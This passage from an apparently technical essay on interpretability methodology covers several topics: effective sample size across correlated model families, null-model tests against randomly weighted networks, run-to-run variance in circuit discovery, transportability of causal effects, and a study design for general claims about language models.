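independent models. For twelve models in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.8, the result is $12 / (1 + 3 \times 0.8) = 12/3.4 \approx 3.5$. If families also resemble one another, with a correlation of $r$ between models from different ones, the denominator grows by $(n-m)r$. The correlations in this table are only illustrations.

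| Models | Correlation within families | Correlation between families | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in three families | 0.8 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 24 in three families | 0.8 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 12 in twelve families | – | 0 | 12 |
| 12 in three families | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Doubling the number of models per family adds almost no evidence, but including models from new families helps a lot. Even so, with a correlation of 0.3 between families, an unlimited number of families would count as only about 3.3 independent models ($1/0.3$).

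How much of this correlation is a problem depends on the claim. Similarity that comes from training on web text weakens a claim about neural networks in general, but not a claim about models trained on web text, because all those models share it.

### Dead salmon and random networks

A finding can also recur in every model because the method would produce it in any network. In one neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time identified regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It cites studies in which maps of the pixels that an image classifier relies on still looked plausible after researchers had randomised its weights, and in which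 SAEs found apparently meaningful features in random Transformers. Causal methods can have this problem too, as the perfect alignments in untrained Pythia models showed.

The remedy they propose is to repeat the whole analysis on null models, such as copies of the network with random weights. If $T$ is the score in the real model and $T_b$ is the score in the $b$th of $B$ null models, the p-value is

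$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose an alignment search reaches an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.85 in a trained model, and one of 20 random copies does at least as well. Then $\hat p = 2/21 \approx 0.095$, which is weak evidence. If none of the copies does as well, $\hat p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. Linear probes could read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, a Transformer from 2018, far more accurately than chance. But they did not do significantly better on any layer of BERT than on the same layer of the random networks. For parts of speech, the probes did significantly better than on the random networks only in BERT's middle layers.

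The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produce in Pythia-160M. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the vectors passed through layers with random weights, the resulting activations still explained about 38%. The trained model's later layers did clearly better than this baseline, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its token vectors contain, though the token vectors already held most of the location information.

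A null model with all its weights randomised tests whether training matters at all, while one that keeps the trained token vectors and randomises the rest tests whether the later layers add anything. For a claim that two models share features, a suitable baseline is how well their features match when both have random weights, since receiving the same tokens could itself produce some matches.

Méloux and colleagues write that no dead salmon can survive a test against fully random networks. This is too strong, because a test at the 5% level still lets through up to one in twenty false findings, and researchers often test dozens of layers. Beating a random network also leaves other explanations open, so they ask researchers to test those as well, and to report a range of explanations when the data fit more than one. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

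### How much circuits vary from run to run

Even within one model, a circuit is an estimate from a limited set of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much this estimate changes when researchers repeat the analysis. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. With the gradient-based estimates of edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

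The researchers then drew 100 new samples from the same prompts and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit for each sample in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters. Pairs of these circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, and the Llama circuits varied more than those in GPT-2. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this overlap exceeds 0.8.

The search settings mattered even more. In one Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges for the Greater-Than task. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of the prompts, but the two shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). The low overlap between circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) is less informative about the mechanism, because those circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts or more.

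Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the sources of this variation. Part of it comes from the method, since they greatly reduced the variation between samples by improving EAP-IG. They consider large differences in a circuit's score between prompts mostly harmless, because many of the extreme values result from how the score is defined. Variation between phrasings is more serious, since they found that different prompt templates tend to activate different circuits. Wording can therefore distort a comparison between models, as the length of the numbers can in arithmetic.

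Méloux and colleagues found that circuits stayed fairly stable when they paraphrased the prompts, with an average overlap of 0.80. But this average covers fewer tasks than the 0.56 average, because they did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts.

### Transportability

Causal inference has a name for the problem of applying an experimental result somewhere else. A causal effect is transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new setting from experiments in the old one and observations in the new one. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the example of a treatment tested in Los Angeles that officials want to use in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age $z$ is the same in both cities, the result for New York is

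$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

where $x$ is the treatment, $y$ is the outcome and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger people and 30 in older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, the average effect there is 16 points. If 40% are younger in New York, it is 22.

The calculation assumes that age-specific effects are the same in both settings, which observations alone cannot establish. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a selection diagram, a causal diagram with an extra arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Anyone who leaves out an arrow is claiming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has an extra arrow, the old experiment provides no information about the new setting.

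The diagram is simple for new prompts in the same language model, because the weights haven't changed and only the mix of prompts can differ. A researcher who has measured the effect for each type of prompt can reweight the results to match the new mix. Joshi and colleagues suggest using transportability to predict which prompts a model edit will affect, because edits often fail when someone rephrases the question.

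Training sets all of a new model's weights afresh, so every component could work differently and the diagram should include every arrow. To remove one, a researcher needs a reason from outside the theory, such as shared ancestry or success in earlier models. Researchers can then use the theory to derive a prediction from that assumption. Suppose a patch in model A has an effect of 0.8 on numbers that the tokenizer keeps whole and 0.3 on numbers that it splits. If 90% of the test numbers are whole in model A and 20% in model B, the average effect is 0.75 in A and should be 0.40 in B if the models share the mechanism. A result near 0.40 in B would suggest that the models differ mainly in their tokenizers, while a result near zero would count against a shared mechanism.

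Researchers can run the experiment on a new model if they have its weights. They need transportability for models that they cannot access or that do not exist yet.

### A study that could support a general claim

Suppose the claim is that language models compare two numbers digit by digit, starting with the first. A convincing study could go as follows:

1. Define the population, for example open-weight language models with over a billion parameters that get at least 95% of comparisons right. Write down the algorithm, a rival such as estimating each number's size, and the IIA that would count as success.
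2. Choose the models before looking inside them. Group them by ancestry, counting distilled and fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Then draw groups at random, making sure to include state space models and hybrids.
3. Vary the data deliberately. Existing families differ in text, tokenizer and design all at once, so also train small models in every combination. Two designs, two datasets, two tokenizers and five random starts make 40 models.
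4. Develop the method on some families and hold back the rest. Publish the prompts, settings and predictions, then test the held-out families once.
5. Match the interventions. Use the same number pairs, the same kind of replacement activations, equally simple alignment maps and the same amount of searching in every model. The relevant layer may differ, so search for it by the same rule.
6. Run the same analysis on random copies of each model, and test the rival algorithm too. To check that the search works in every architecture, try it on small models known to contain the mechanism.
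7. Report results by family, with the variation between prompts, repeated searches and training runs.

The number of held-out families limits how general the conclusion can be. If a share $q$ of all families has the mechanism, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen families all have it is $q^k$. The smallest share for which this chance is at least 5% is $q = 0.05^{1/k}$.

| Held-out families, all successful | Smallest share compatible with the result |
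|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 59 | 95% |

A mechanism found in all three families tested could therefore still be absent from most families. Few research groups could test 59 unrelated families, if that many exist, so a claim about nearly all models would have to rely partly on theory or on the controlled training runs. The calculation also assumes that the tested families were drawn at random from the population. Future models can't be included in that draw, so a new architecture or training method would require a new test.
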